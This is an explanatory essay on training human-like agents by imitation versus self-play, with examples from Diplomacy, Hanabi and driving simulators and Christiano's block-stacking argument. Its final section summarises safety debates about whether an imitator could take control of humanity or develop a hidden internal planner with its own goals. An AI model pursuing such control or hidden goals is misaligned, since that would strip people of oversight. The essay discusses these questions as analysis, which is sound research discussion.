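Whichever agent was alone against six copies of the other did badly, so DORA wasn't simply the weaker player. Even two runs of the same training method produced agents that couldn't play well together, as we would expect from the example of the unmarked track.

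*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used a model of human play to constrain self-play. Its agent, Diplodocus, used the kind of KL-regularised search that improved human-like chess engines, with a penalty for departing from a policy cloned from human games. The strength of the penalty varied during training, so the simulated players ranged from close imitators of people to players who mostly pursued their own advantage.

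The researchers then ran 200 games, each with one agent and six people who didn't know which player was the agent. The better version of Diplodocus scored 27% and ranked first among the 43 participants with at least five games. DORA scored 13% and ranked 32nd. The margins of error are too wide to show that Diplodocus was better than the best people. Three experts also reviewed the games without knowing which agent was which, and all of them chose a version of Diplodocus as the agent they would most like to cooperate with.

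Starting with networks trained on human games was not enough to preserve human conventions. Without a penalty for departing from human play, such agents predicted people's moves less and less accurately as self-play continued. Diplodocus, which had the penalty, became much stronger and still predicted those moves accurately. In the tournament, it used a very weak penalty for its own moves and a range of stronger ones for its model of the other players, so it expected them to play like humans but chose its own moves mainly to win.

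Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other a limited number of hints. A hint that a card is red could mean "play this" or "keep this", depending on what the group expects. Bakhtin and colleagues cite earlier research in which simple forms of self-play did poorly with people or human-like partners in Hanabi. They also mention methods that try to produce compatible partners without human data, which have had some success in simplified settings but have not matched people in large collaborative games.

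### Whose behaviour to copy

Even a perfect record of human behaviour doesn't show which people a system should resemble. When Wang and colleagues took a policy cloned from drivers in Singapore and tested it on Boston's roads, it kept to the left. In one scene it steered into the oncoming lane and caused a head-on collision within four seconds. Overall, it failed to reach 63% of its destinations, compared with 14% after self-play on Boston maps. In more than half of those failures, it ran out of time without crashing or leaving the road, so driving on the wrong side explains only part of the result.

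Other choices of population are harder to notice. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* took its 30 minutes of driving only from the car that carried Waymo's sensors, because that car's recorded path is usually the most accurate. This is a sensible way to get clean data, but it doesn't give a random sample of drivers on the road.

The training method can also imitate some members of a population better than others. Jacob and colleagues found that their search-based Diplomacy policies predicted strong players' moves better than weak players'. This may be because strong players are more predictable, but a developer who wanted to simulate beginners would need to check how well the method imitates them.

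Which people a model should imitate depends on its use. A company testing a car in Boston needs simulated traffic that behaves like Boston drivers, including the impatient ones, while a driving school might want traffic that behaves like careful drivers. Recordings can show how either group drives, but somebody has to choose the group first.

### Situations that nobody recorded

A policy may face unfamiliar situations because it has drifted away from the recorded behavior or because something unusual happens around it. InterPlan, a test for driving software, adds roadworks, crashed cars and jaywalking pedestrians to recorded scenes. It scores safety, progress, comfort and obedience to traffic rules on a scale from 0 to 100.

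On the official set of 80 scenes, TerraZero's driving policy scored 70.87, and the best policy trained purely by imitation, FlowDrive, scored 36.96. The gap on ordinary scenes was much smaller, at 94.19 against 85.37. TerraZero had trained in randomly generated scenes with the same kinds of hazards, while the imitation policies had only what the recordings contained. The advantage depends partly on the test, and it was smaller on a set of 335 edited scenes, where TerraZero scored 71.31 and the best imitation policy 61.82.

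These results show that self-play can teach competent driving in situations the recordings don't cover, but they can't establish whether the driving is human-like, because no person drove through the edited scenes. Some drivers would wait behind a crashed car and others would squeeze past it, and there is no way to tell from the reward or the original recording how many would do each.

Researchers could record how people drive in a simulator, but that would mean collecting new demonstrations. Judges could rule out absurd responses but couldn't reliably say how often people respond in each way.

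### What people knew and the recording omits

Suppose drivers pass a child on the pavement in 1,000 recorded scenes. In 100 of them, the child glances at the road as if about to step out, and the driver brakes. The recordings include the child's position but not where the child is looking, so the policy gets the same input in all 1,000 scenes.

The policy with the lowest log loss brakes 10% of the time in every scene. On average, it brakes in only 10 of the 100 dangerous scenes and in 90 of the 900 safe ones. It has learned how often to brake but not when. More recordings of the same kind won't help, and neither will a judge who sees only what the policy sees.

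A record of chess moves alone leaves out how much time the players had left, and Otter predicted people's moves better when it also received the clock. Some communication between road users is harder to recover. Wang and colleagues point out that the realism score doesn't directly assess horns, signals or courtesy gestures, though their effects may appear in how the cars move. A simulated driver might learn that people sometimes stop for no visible reason, when they actually stopped because another driver waved to them.

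### Which human faults to leave out

Cornelisse and colleagues argue that simulated drivers should crash only when their designers intend them to. If one scene in ten contains an accidental fault, an engineer has to work out whether each crash comes from a problem with the software being tested or with the simulator. The researchers suggest tuning the drivers to a chosen collision rate, which could be low for routine tests and high for tests of emergencies.

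A reward can remove a fault while demonstrations preserve other habits. The policy trained with 30 minutes of recorded driving slowed to a more human pace, but its reward penalised every crash. It caused collisions in 0.7% of scenes among replayed drivers, compared with 1.6% for the SMART model, which was trained on 52 days of driving. Similar training with three hours of recordings also made the remaining crashes less severe, with 2.0% involving a change of speed above 15 miles per hour, compared with 23.3% for pure self-play.

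Developers can use other evidence to remove recorded crashes that are only labelling errors, but they can't tell from the recordings whether a simulator should keep the real lapses. The realism score doesn't resolve this either, since the hypothetical error-free driver ranked near the bottom on it.

### The case against mimicry

Paul Christiano, the lead author of the 2017 paper on learning from comparisons, argues against imitation as a training goal in *Against mimicry*, an Arbital essay about safe AI. Machines and people have different abilities, he argues, so a machine often can't match a person exactly, and the closest match may be useless. He acknowledges that imitation seems to rule out most catastrophes, because the system should do only what its user would do in the same situation.

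In his example, a person stacks blocks successfully in three seconds 95% of the time and knocks the pile over the other 5%. A robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over just as a person does. If the robot stacks the blocks with probability s and otherwise knocks them over, the probability that it does the same thing as the person is 0.05 × (1 − s). This is highest when s is zero, so the best imitator by this measure knocks the pile over every time.

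KL divergence doesn't solve the problem. The RLHF penalty uses the divergence from the robot's behaviour to the person's, which is infinite if the robot ever stacks the blocks slowly, because the person never does. It is about 3.0 if the robot always fails. The divergence in the opposite direction, which ranks policies as log loss does, is infinite for every version of the robot, because none can stack the blocks in three seconds. If the robot did this by luck once in a thousand attempts, log loss would be finite, and lowest if all the other attempts failed. Training against an ideal discriminator, as in GAIL, would also favour constant failure, because the discriminator could always identify a slow stack as the robot's.

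The proof that log loss picks out the human distribution assumes that the policy can match that distribution. The example doesn't contradict the proof, but it shows how badly imitation can go when this assumption fails. Chess networks that copy grandmasters' moves but can't calculate like them have a milder form of the same problem.

One reply is to change what counts as a match. If the comparison ignores time, the robot can copy the person perfectly by stacking slowly in 95% of attempts and failing in 5%. Developers already make such choices when they pick the features in a realism score or the inputs to a discriminator. Ignoring time makes imitation work in this example, but somebody had to decide that speed was unimportant, because the recordings didn't show that. For a simulated driver, speed might matter a lot.

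Christiano thinks the sensible response is to go back to maximising a score, for instance by having a person rate how well each action reproduces the intended behaviour. The person can judge that a slow success is a better substitute for a fast success than a collapse is, which demonstrations can't show. But Christiano is still interested in repairing imitation, because maximisation has its own problems.

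He is less worried about information that people have and machines lack, because a machine can predict the person's behaviour from whatever its own sensors detect. This settles how to define the training goal, but it doesn't make the result useful, as the example of the driver who brakes at random beside the child shows.

Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that no person has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept human extinction if they did. A system that did both would be an extremely poor imitation of a person, they reason, and an advanced imitator is likely to be a good one. The paper answers six opposing arguments, including a different one by Christiano, but not the block-stacking example. That example is compatible with the paper's conclusion, because a robot that always knocks over the blocks is useless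 but still does only things that people do. However, it weakens the inference that a system trained to imitate people will imitate them well.

Another objection is that an imitator might learn an internal planner, which could develop goals of its own. *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* argues that a network good enough to copy human decisions would probably have to reproduce some of the planning behind them. Cohen and Hutter reply to a related argument that a planner inside the network would have no reason to model its effects on the outside world, because during training its choices visibly affected only the computation of the next prediction. Neither side offers experimental evidence.

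Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway* proposes changing the demonstrations to suit the machine. A person performs the task while trying to look like the machine, the machine is trained to look like the person, and an evaluator tries to tell them apart. In the block example, the person would learn to stack slowly, and the robot could then copy a successful demonstration. The method works only if both can do the task in the same way, so it would fail if the person could only walk and the machine could only crawl.

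This is a promising answer for a robot that needs to stack blocks. It doesn't help a developer who wants to know how people stack blocks, because someone who slows down to be easier to copy isn't stacking them as they normally would.
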